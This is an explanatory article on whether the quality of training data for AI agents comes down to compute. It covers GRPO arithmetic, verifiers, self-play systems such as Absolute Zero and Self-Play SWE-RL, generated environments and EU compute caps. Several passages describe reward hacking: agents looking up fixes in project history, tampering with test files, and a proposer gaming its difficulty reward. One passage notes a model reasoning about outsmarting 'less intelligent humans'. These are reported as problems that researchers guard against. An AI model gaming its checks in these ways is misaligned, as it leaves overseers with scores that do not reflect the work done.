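# Whether the quality of training data for AI agents comes down to compute

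## What agentic training data are, and what it would mean for them to come down to compute

An AI agent is a language model that works through software. It runs commands, edits files or fills in web forms, reads the results and picks its next step. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. In addition to the text from which language models first learn, someone has to supply the tasks, the software in which the agent carries them out, and the checks.

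Language models can now write much of the training data for agents. One view is that developers can therefore get good data by using more computing power. The opposing view is that more computing power cannot replace expert judgement, contact with real systems or the design of reliable checks. The disagreement also matters for law, because the European Union already regulates models partly by the amount of computation used to train them.

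### One bug, one task

A software repair task has all the parts. Suppose a repository (a project's code and its change history) holds a date-handling library, and a user once reported that the library rejected 29 February in leap years. A programmer fixed the bug long ago, so both the broken and repaired versions exist.

An environment is the software world an agent acts in, made up of the actions it can take and the rules that determine their effects. Here it is a container, a sealed and reproducible copy of an operating system, with the repository inside as it stood just before the fix. The agent acts by issuing shell commands and editing files. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, allows up to 200 turns per attempt and uses more than 20,000 ready-made repository images. The agents in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) have only a shell tool and must search, edit and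 test through it.

A task is an instruction to the agent within an environment, together with a way of scoring the result. Here the instruction is the bug report, and the scoring is done by a verifier, a program that runs the project's tests after the agent submits its change. The tests for leap years are called fail-to-pass because they fail on the old code and should pass on a correct fix. The rest of the suite is called pass-to-pass because it already passes and has to keep passing. These tests stop an agent from earning a reward with a change that accepts 29 February in every year. The verifier also needs checking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that runs the verifier on the repository before and after the reference fix, and requires the first run to fail and the second to pass.

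A rollout is one attempt by a model at a task. To fix a bug, for example, the agent might open some files, follow a wrong lead, find the faulty line, change it, and submit the result. The recorded steps form a trajectory, and developers can train a model to imitate good trajectories. A model's pass rate on a task is the share of its rollouts that the verifier accepts.

The distinction between an environment and a task is not always clear in practice. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They report that one copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

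### The training loop

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The current model tries to fix the same bug several times independently, the verifier tests each patch, and the procedure compares the scores within the group (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, *FC-SWE*, 2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from Nvidia, reports 16 tasks with 64 rollouts each in one such step, or 1,024 attempts.

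The comparison yields a number for each rollout, its advantage. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then raises the probability of what the model did in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push, within limits on how far one update may move the model. The updated model makes the next round of attempts.

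Say that 2 of 8 rollouts fix the leap-year bug. Successes score 1 and failures 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, and the compute used for the eight attempts is wasted.

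| Successes in 8 rollouts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

*sGPO* (2026) points out that a success carries the most weight when it is the only one in its group, with a weight of $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$. The scores across the whole group, however, are most spread out when successes and failures are evenly split.

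Dead groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that, with 16 rollouts per question on questions with checkable answers, every rollout failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems that produce dead groups and relative test performance. Weaker models also fail more often, so the correlation doesn't show how much the dead groups themselves lower performance.

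More rollouts can make some hard tasks usable for training. If a model's pass rate is $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts gives no signal is $(1-p)^G + p^G$. At a pass rate of 2%, that chance is about 85% for groups of 8 and about 27% for groups of 64. The larger groups use eight times as much compute to make up for the poor match between task and model. If the pass rate is exactly zero, increasing the group size doesn't help. FC-SWE is one attempt to make use of failures. After a patch fails, the model tries again from the original repository, with access to the failed patch and the verifier's feedback.

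### What makes the data good

Four properties decide whether tasks are worth training on. The first is a sound score. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. An agent can easily do this by looking up the programmer's fix if the project's later history is still in the container. Scores can also be too low, when a test requires a detail that the bug report never mentioned and so rejects a good repair. The Beam developers had an agent write down the testable requirements from the prompt and the starting code before it looked at the hidden tests.

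Because of the same arithmetic, tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Nemotron-Cascade 2 removed tasks that every rollout passed and a random 90% of those that none did. Keeping a few of the tasks that no rollout passed makes sense, since the model may be able to learn from them after some training. A task's difficulty therefore depends on the model and how far it has been trained. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy to train on, and somebody has to make harder ones.

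The third property is variety. An agent trained on a thousand near-copies of the leap-year bug may learn to recognize that bug but learn little about fixing bugs in general.

Last, the skill has to carry over to the work that the developer wants done. Li and colleagues list correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity as dimensions of quality. Fidelity is related to carry-over, since a task may run perfectly in a simulator that behaves differently from the real system. But fidelity describes the environment, while carry-over shows up only in the trained model. A model might learn a useful habit from a crude simulation, or learn something too narrow to matter from a faithful one. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Li and colleagues judge that methods for testing correctness are well established but that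 methods for the other three dimensions are still preliminary, which leaves carry-over among the hardest parts of quality to establish.

### Compute and caps

Compute here means an amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. Generating one token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, according to the rule in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those used for a given token, which in some designs are only part of the total.

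The rule can be used to estimate the compute needed to generate rollouts. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) projected that a demanding task would be used five times over its life, with 64 rollouts per use and half a million tokens per rollout, for a total of 160 million tokens. Generating those tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes about $3.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, not counting any compute for updating the model or writing the task.

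A compute cap is a legal limit or trigger based on the number of FLOP used to train a model. The best-known example is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that agentic training data "come down to compute" is making up to three claims, each of which can be true without the others. Let $Q(C, H)$ be the quality of a body of training data that took $C$ FLOP and $H$ hours of human work to make. One can measure $Q$ by how much a given model improves at the intended work after a fixed amount of training on the data. If the amount of training varied, a developer could credit the data with gains that came from training longer.

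Sufficiency is the claim that after a one-off supply of human-made material, more compute keeps raising quality. Formally, $Q(C, H_0)$ continues to rise with $C$ while human work stays fixed at $H_0$. If quality stopped rising however much compute was added, that would count against this claim.

Exchange is the claim that some finite amount of extra compute, $\Delta C$, can make up for the loss of an hour of human work: $Q(C + \Delta C, H - 1) = Q(C, H)$. The claim can be true even if $\Delta C$ is absurdly large, but an hour of expert work that no amount of compute could replace would refute it. Erdil and colleagues, whose company sells environments, seem to deny Exchange when they call data and compute complements, arguing that a laboratory that skimps on tasks wastes the compute it uses for training. Their argument is weaker against Exchange than it looks, because it concerns the compute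 used to attempt tasks, while Exchange concerns the compute used to make them. Two inputs can also make each other more productive and still substitute for each other at the margin.

Either claim can be true without the other. Quality might keep rising with compute but never pass a limit that one more hour of an expert's time would raise, in which case Sufficiency holds and Exchange fails. Or a developer might replace nine in ten hours of human review with compute, but find that quality stops improving once the last reviewer leaves, in which case Exchange holds over that range and Sufficiency fails.

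Counting is the claim that a cap on compute would include the compute used this way. Whether it would depends on how regulators tally compute, and the choice can greatly change the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP on search to produce each move and about $10^{11}$ on training on that move, so a tally of the training alone would miss more than 99% of the total. They propose counting such self-play, because the moves depend on the state of the model in training, and leaving out compute that produced datasets other models could reuse. Under that rule, a stock of generated environments could well go uncounted.

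Caps limit the creation of environments only if Counting holds together with either Sufficiency or Exchange. If Counting fails, a developer can generate any number of tasks without their counting toward the cap. If only Counting holds, the cap restricts something that does not determine the data's quality, and the developer can still improve the data by hiring people.

### What people supply once and what they must keep supplying

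Every method in this field depends on human work at some point, so the presence of human work does little to settle whether data quality comes down to compute. Much of the dispute is about whether that work has to continue. A programming language, a proof checker (a program that tests each step of a mathematical proof) and a base model trained on human text are one-off inputs, because any number of new tasks can use them once they exist. Expert verdicts on each new attempt, or bug reports from real users, are recurring inputs if training stalls when they stop.

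*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort training methods into five levels. At the first level, people supply an answer or judgement for every training example. At the second, a reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many attempts. At the third, the consequences of actions in an environment provide the score, and at the fourth, models also generate the tasks and environments. At the fifth, which the paper treats as an ideal, the model, its tasks and its feedback all develop together. A method with automatic scoring is still close to the first level if a person must supply an answer for each task, whereas an environment's fixed rules can score any number of new trajectories.

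By that standard the leap-year task is a mixture. The language's interpreter and the testing tool are one-off inputs, but the bug report, the fix and the tests came from people working on that one fault, and each new task of this kind needs its own set. *GLM-5* (2026), a model developer's technical report, describes collecting a large corpus of real bug reports and the code changes that resolved them, then using software to install each project and extract the tests. Compute has taken over much of the work of turning these records into tasks, but the records still come from programmers.

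Some inputs can be either one-off or recurring. A base model is a one-off input for a single training run, but a recurring one if each new generation needs newer human text. A verifier can also become a recurring input when agents find a way around it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task against reward hacking, and as long as people have to do that checking, they must keep supplying sound scores.

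## The case for self-play: models that set and solve their own tasks

Self-play is training in which models generate the tasks or opponents they learn from. With language models, a proposer usually writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and the same model often plays both roles. Self-play is the most direct test of Sufficiency because, if it worked without limit, people would have to supply only a starting kit, and compute could produce all further training data.

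The inspiration is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules of each game. Playing itself gave AlphaZero an opponent of exactly its own strength, and the rules determined who won. For a language model, a proposer that sets tasks has to replace the opponent, and something outside the model has to replace the rules in judging the results.

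### Why replace human-made tasks

Part of the case for self-play is the human effort it could save. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers no longer needs people to write out the reasoning, but it still needs them to supply questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effort of producing enough good ones may soon become unsustainable. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating data for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents carry out requests, took five months of human effort.

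Another part of the case concerns systems that surpass people, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may have little left to learn from human-made tasks. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this point to programming in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They argue that an agent trained on people's bug reports and tests mainly learns to replay and refine what human developers did, and does not discover new kinds of problems by itself.

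Tasks also have to get harder as the model improves, and a proposer that improves along with the solver could keep supplying harder ones.

The argument about difficulty is the most secure of these, because it follows from the arithmetic of training. The argument about superhuman systems is weaker than it sounds, since people can pose problems that they cannot solve. A superhuman mathematician could still learn something from a human-made task, such as an open conjecture paired with a proof checker. Human ability limits training mostly when a person has to supply the answer or judge the result.

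### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

In Absolute Zero, the model writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program, and the output becomes the correct answer. The model can therefore set itself tasks that it often gets wrong, because it doesn't have to supply the correct answer when it sets the task.

Suppose the program counts the different letters in a word, and the input is "banana". Python returns 3. The program, input and output form a triplet, and hiding one part of a triplet makes a task:

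- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input. "Cat" is as good an answer as "banana", because Python checks only that the program returns 3.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests the program on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

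For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a new program and input. For induction, it takes a program from the pool and writes new inputs and the description. Python rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

The pool starts from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it. When the model writes new deduction and abduction tasks, its prompt includes some of its earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different. Training then updates a single set of weights for both roles. It compares each score with the average for its role and task type, using six averages in all, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

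### What the proposer is rewarded for

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar{r}$ is the average pass rate over several attempts, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

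| Successes in 8 attempts | Pass rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver solves at least once, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the most. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved in four of eight gets 0.5.

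Chance narrows the gap between the text and the formula. The proposer can't choose a measured pass rate. It can only write a task that the solver has some underlying probability $p$ of solving. If $p$ is 1%, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time, and the proposer earns nothing. Over many tasks with $n$ attempts each, the expected reward works out at

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues, who use a rescaled version of the same reward, put the best target at around 0.2. With 64 attempts, the best $p$ falls to about 0.06. A developer who uses more compute to measure pass rates therefore pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

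This reward contributed less to Absolute Zero's performance than its prominence in the argument for self-play suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to work from its prompt, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they instead stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks.

### How good the results were

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Their best model with 7 billion parameters, which started from a coding model, averaged 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on human-curated tasks. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its self-play used only code puzzles. Larger models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

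The 1.8-point lead depends on the starting model. The runner-up, Open-Reasoner-Zero, was trained on 57,000 curated problems and started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. From the same model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8 and Open-Reasoner-Zero 48.6. Curated problems also did better on Llama 3.1 8B, where they added 4.5 points and self-play added 3.2. These comparisons suggest that self-made puzzles came close to thousands of human-curated problems, but don't show that they were better.

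The Llama version also produced some reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that writes its own tasks still needs oversight.

Newer models have overtaken these scores. The best 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero scored 10% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *SPADE* that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scores 47.4% before any self-play. The scoring methods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Absolute Zero now matters mainly as a demonstration that the self-play loop can work. Its tasks were short puzzles that needed no work in a larger software environment. *SPADE* extends self-play to models with 30 billion parameters and has them write whole environments.

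### Self-Play SWE-RL: breaking and repairing real software

Self-Play SWE-RL, which first appeared in December 2025, moves the self-play loop into real repositories. Wei and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but would never learn what real codebases contain, because the rules of the language aren't enough to work that out.

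The system receives containers that hold a repository and the software it depends on, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. In the date-handling library, the proposer would first explore the code, find out how to run the tests, and write a script that runs them. It might then delete the leap-year rule and adjust the surrounding code so that the library still runs. Finally, it would remove the tests that catch the fault, since existing tests often miss real bugs.

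Software then checks the bug. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is added, and removing the chosen tests must hide some of those failures. The software also restores each altered file on its own. If this doesn't make any failing test pass, the file had nothing to do with the bug, and the system rejects the task.

The solver receives the broken library and the deleted tests, which specify what the code should do. The system erases the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code, and it restores the test files before scoring, in case the solver has tampered with them. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Some failed repairs become new tasks, in which the solver must fix both the original bug and the damage from the earlier attempt. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs and say that they resemble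 the mistakes developers make while writing code.

#### The comparison with human-written issues

Wei and colleagues started with an early version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. They trained it once by self-play and once on issues written or curated by people, using the same containers and settings. The run on human data also had the matching tests and the commands for running them. Self-play raised the score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 harder public problems. The self-play run stayed ahead of the human-data run throughout training, even though both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and self-play had used only tests.

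This is good evidence for Exchange, at least for one kind of human work. Using compute to invent bugs more than made up for the loss of people's issue descriptions and test lists. Both runs used the same repositories, so the experiment can't show whether compute could replace those too.

A standard run used 512 graphics processors, of which 448 generated rollouts and 64 trained the model. Counting only the compute used for training would therefore leave out most of the total, as it would for AlphaGo Zero.

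#### One-line bugs

The wording of the proposer's prompt affected how well the solver did. When a plain prompt asked only for bugs, the model made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These taught the solver little, and this version did worst. A second prompt told the model to remove substantial pieces of code, so the solver had to rebuild what was missing. The best results came from combining this prompt with a third, which told the model to undo selected changes from the project's history. People wrote the prompts, and programmers made the changes recorded in the history, so the improvement over the plain prompt came from human input.

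The reward for difficulty, by contrast, added little over a simpler reward based only on whether a bug was valid. Wei and colleagues think a single pass rate, measured over a few attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. Training both roles together did help. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one whose proposer kept changing.

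Wei and colleagues also explain the limits of the comparison with Go. A clever enough proposer could insert code that fails at random, then scramble the whole codebase so that nobody could find it. The proposer could set the failure rate to earn its highest reward, and the solver would learn nothing. The proposer could also keep making one narrow kind of task longer, such as multiplication with more and more digits. They therefore advise developers to base tasks on large and varied collections of real code and to keep the proposer close to its original instructions. They also think that skill in human language requires continued exposure to it, which would make human language a recurring input.

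#### Smaller gains elsewhere

Other teams have gained less from the method. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, built their own version with a Qwen3 coding model and 101 starting issues. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose 1.4 points, from 27.7% to 29.1%. This result does not refute the original, because the model, the number of repositories and the scale of training all differed. But it suggests that the original gain depends on conditions that smaller projects may not meet.

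One apparent cause is that most of the generated tasks gave no learning signal. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues had the solver attempt 63 tasks four times each. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on three, so 50 tasks (79%) gave no signal. A proposer that exactly hit the best target for Absolute Zero's reward would leave only about 18% of such groups of four attempts without a signal. To fix this, they had a stronger model demonstrate repairs on some of the failed tasks and rewarded the proposer for tasks that were useful for training. The score then reached 31.7%, but pure self-play is supposed to work without a stronger model.

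### Other systems and the strongest result of 2026

R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues published in 2025, starts with two copies of one model. One writes reasoning problems and the other solves them. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of checking answers with an interpreter. This majority vote takes little compute and works for questions that no program can check, but it rewards the model for agreeing with itself even when it is wrong.

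Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, compared several of these methods on software repair. They adapted each one to the same 9-billion-parameter model and gave each 36,000 generated tasks over three rounds. The model scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified before training, 41.8% after R-Zero, 44.4% after Absolute Zero and 47.0% after Self-Play SWE-RL. It reached 50.4% with their own method, which summarizes the solver's past failures and writes tasks based on them. They had an interest in the outcome, and R-Zero was designed for a different kind of problem. Still, the ranking fits a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which found that methods with stronger verifiers have shown stronger self-improvement.

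Tools can also extend what a model can learn from itself. *Agent0* (2025) combines tool use with several rounds of joint improvement between agents, and reports gains of 18% in mathematical reasoning and 24% in general reasoning. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to search. The proposer writes questions that take several steps to answer, and both the proposer and the solver rely on an external search system.

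Explorer-Zero has perhaps the strongest agentic result of 2026, because its self-play comes close to matching training on human-written tasks in an environment with many apps. Its proposer explores the environment, states a task and then carries it out. The system saves the final state, such as the contents of the apps' databases, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state from the same start. The proposer shows that the task is possible by completing it, and the saved state serves as the test, so nobody has to write a separate one.

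The proposer can also save states along the way. A failed attempt that reaches two of four saved states earns 0.5, so the solver can still learn from a group of failed attempts if some got further than others. The proposer's reward for difficulty is $1 - |2\bar{r} - 1|$, which peaks at a pass rate of one half. One success in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.25, compared with 0.875 in Absolute Zero. The proposer also earns slightly more for tasks with more steps and more varied actions.

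On AppWorld, the 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.67% of the test tasks after self-play, compared with 62.65% after reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks beat training on human-written tasks alone in all three environments tested, although the combination also involved more training. Compute thus replaced most of the work of writing AppWorld's tasks and checks, but people had still built the apps.

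### What "zero data" leaves in

In this literature, "zero data" means that people wrote no tasks or answers for this stage of training. Every system still begins with a base model that learned from human text, and the choice of base model affects what self-play can achieve. Absolute Zero improved a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters by 10.2 points, but Llama 3.1 8B by only 3.2.

The base model also shapes the tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models generate 1,000 queries each without examples, and the collections varied greatly between models. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. The best score without examples was 12.0, and prompting with a whole dataset of examples raised it to 29.1.

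Even a few human examples can improve self-play. Tests that check whether a program works can't show whether a bug is realistic, so the bugs generated in self-play can become less like those people make. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that adding a small reference set of bugs from the intended sources raised the average repair rate by 7 points over ordinary self-play.

People make most of these contributions only once, but prompts and validity checks need more human work if the proposer finds a way around them. The table lists the main contributions besides the base model.

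| System | Material and software from people | Rules that people designed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter; one optional seed program | Three task types; prompts; rewards; checks on programs |
| Self-Play SWE-RL | Repositories with their dependencies, tests and change history | Bug-writing prompts; validity checks; rewards |
| R-Zero | None beyond the base model | Two roles; prompts; majority vote |
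| Agent0 | External tools | Roles; rounds of joint training |
| Dr. Zero | Search system and the documents it searches | Multi-step question format; rewards |
| Socratic-SWE | Repositories; a trusted set of validation tasks | Format for describing skills; four validity checks; rewards |
| Explorer-Zero | Simulated environments and their starting states | Rules for matching states; prompts; task filter; rewards |

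## The case for generated environments: software worlds written by models

Explorer-Zero generated its own tasks, but its agent worked in apps that people had built. Language models can also write the apps. If they do this well, people would no longer have to supply software for agents to practise on, which would strengthen the case for Sufficiency.

A model can provide an environment by imitating the software, reading each of the agent's actions and making up a reply. This takes a model call at every step, and the replies may contradict each other. For example, an order the agent has cancelled may reappear later. The model can instead write a program once, which then responds to every agent by fixed rules. Li and colleagues trace how developers of such programs started from existing tasks, then from real-world material such as public code, and then moved to writing from scratch.

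### Agent World Model: from a website's name to a working app

Agent World Model writes from scratch. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and obtained 1,000 environments with ten tasks each. The process follows the order in which a software team might work. For a bicycle-rental service, it would go like this:

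1. GPT-5 describes the service. A filter keeps only apps that store and change records, removes near-duplicates and limits the number in any common category.
2. GPT-5 writes ten requests that a user might make, such as moving a Saturday rental to Sunday.
3. It designs a database with the tables that these requests need, such as customers, bicycles and bookings, and fills it with sample records. The Saturday booking has to be there, or no agent could move it.
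4. It lists the tools that an agent will need, such as one that finds a booking and one that changes its date, and then writes the code behind them.
5. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, GPT-5 reads this comparison together with the record of the attempt and decides the score, which is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

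Software runs each part of the environment as soon as it is generated. If a part crashes, the software sends the error message and the faulty code back to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries to fix it. About 87% of the databases, sets of sample records and programs worked the first time. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

Code that runs can still contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, though most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. They classified 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, as impossible to complete.

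Generation cost \$57.09 per 100 environments, or about 57 cents each and 6 cents per task. Of the 57 cents, 24 went to specifying the tools and 2 to writing the checks. At that rate, the 526 environments that Wang and colleagues used for training cost about \$300. Having GPT-5 judge the attempts cost about \$1.80 per training step, or \$173 over a full run of 96 steps. By comparison, Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than \$1 billion a year on environments. This comparison is biased in favor of generated environments, because their price excludes the development of GPT-5 and the researchers' work on the pipeline, and a purchased environment may be far more elaborate.

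### What agents learned in them

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks that were not used to generate the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. In τ²-bench, the agent handles conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. In MCP-Universe, it uses real online services for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model.

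| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Same tasks and tools, with GPT-5 imitating the software | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Agents trained in environments written as code did better than agents trained in GPT-5's imitation of the same software, on all three benchmarks and at all three model sizes. Code therefore appears to be the better use of compute as well as the cheaper option.

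The large gain on BFCLv3 came mostly from easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest function calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. On τ²-bench the gain shrank less, from 9.3 points on the simplest tasks to 4.5 on the hardest. The model seems to have learned more about using tools correctly than about carrying out long tasks.

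*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), in the third row, starts from existing tasks. Models read two public task collections and inferred what software each task required. GPT-4.1 and a large Qwen3 model then wrote 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios. To test an environment, one model called its tools 100 times while another inspected the code and the results. The system discarded any environment whose tools behaved properly less than 85% of the time.

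EnvScaler beat Agent World Model on τ²-bench by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with that benchmark. Another possible explanation is that EnvScaler's training included conversations with a simulated customer, which τ²-bench requires and Agent World Model left out. On BFCLv3, however, the EnvScaler model scored 17 points below the untrained model. Generated environments can therefore improve one kind of tool use and damage another, and a developer who checked only whether the code ran would not notice.

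### Variety and volume

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of environments. Training the smallest model on 10 made it much worse, training on 100 helped, and 526 helped more. But 10 environments contain at most 100 tasks, so this experiment can't show whether the model needed more kinds of software or just more practice.

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its environments are simpler than Agent World Model's. Each is a program that generates any number of puzzles of one kind, at five levels of difficulty, and checks the answers. In one kind of puzzle, the task is to find the path with the lowest total from corner to corner of a grid of numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight programs for each of about 100 keywords, and 418 programs passed the filters. Each training run used about 16,000 puzzles to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but the number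 of environments the puzzles came from varied between runs. The test was Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, on which the model scored 65.9 before this training.

| Environments | Puzzles from each | Score on Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.20 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.85 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.19 |

With the same amount of practice, 400 environments did clearly better than 25 or 100, but 100 did slightly worse than 25. That reversal may be due to luck, since He and colleagues picked the environments at random and give one score for each mix. Another doubt is that many of the keywords came from showing a model sample problems from Big-Bench Hard and a second benchmark. The keywords are too short to leak any answers, but a larger set of environments probably covers more of the topics in the test.

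If variety does matter more than volume, developers have to use compute to write new environments. Running an existing puzzle program for longer takes almost no compute, but it adds little. The gains from new environments last only while the model keeps producing different ones. Agent World Model found no sign of repetition in up to 1,000 environments, using a measure that compares descriptions of the apps, their databases and their tools. But a filter had already removed near-duplicates, and 1,000 is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of tasks that other methods produce.

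### SPADE: training the designer with the agent

Agent World Model and ReSyn write their environments in advance, so they can't supply harder ones as the agent improves. SPADE, published in August 2026, also trains the model that writes the environments. A single model is both proposer and agent, as in Absolute Zero, but SPADE's proposer, which Liu and colleagues call the Environment Designer, writes a complete program instead of a short puzzle. One function in the program starts an episode, and another takes the agent's action, updates the environment and returns what the agent sees, along with any reward.

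The designer works from a document drawn at random from a large collection, and from a memory of earlier environments and how useful they were. It also writes a hint of a few sentences for each environment, giving the main idea without the answer.

#### Hint-based regret

The agent plays each new environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. If $\bar{r}$ is its average score, the hint-based regret of environment $e$ is

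$$\text{regret}(e) = \bar{r}(e \mid \text{hint}) - \bar{r}(e)$$

An agent that has mastered the environment does well with or without the hint, so regret is near zero. Regret is also near zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help. Regret is high when the agent can succeed with the hint but not yet without it. In one environment from Liu and colleagues' main run, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. In another, the hint raised it from 0 to 1.

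The second example has the highest regret possible, yet it would be a poor training task. The agent trains on the attempts made without the hint, and if they all fail, it learns nothing from them under GRPO. SPADE therefore gives regret only 40% of the weight in the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins without the hint. This part of the reward is largest when the win rate is between 40% and 60%, and it shrinks as the rate moves further outside that band. The band mostly determines how difficult the environments are, and the regret term gives a higher reward to those within it that the agent could most readily learn to solve.

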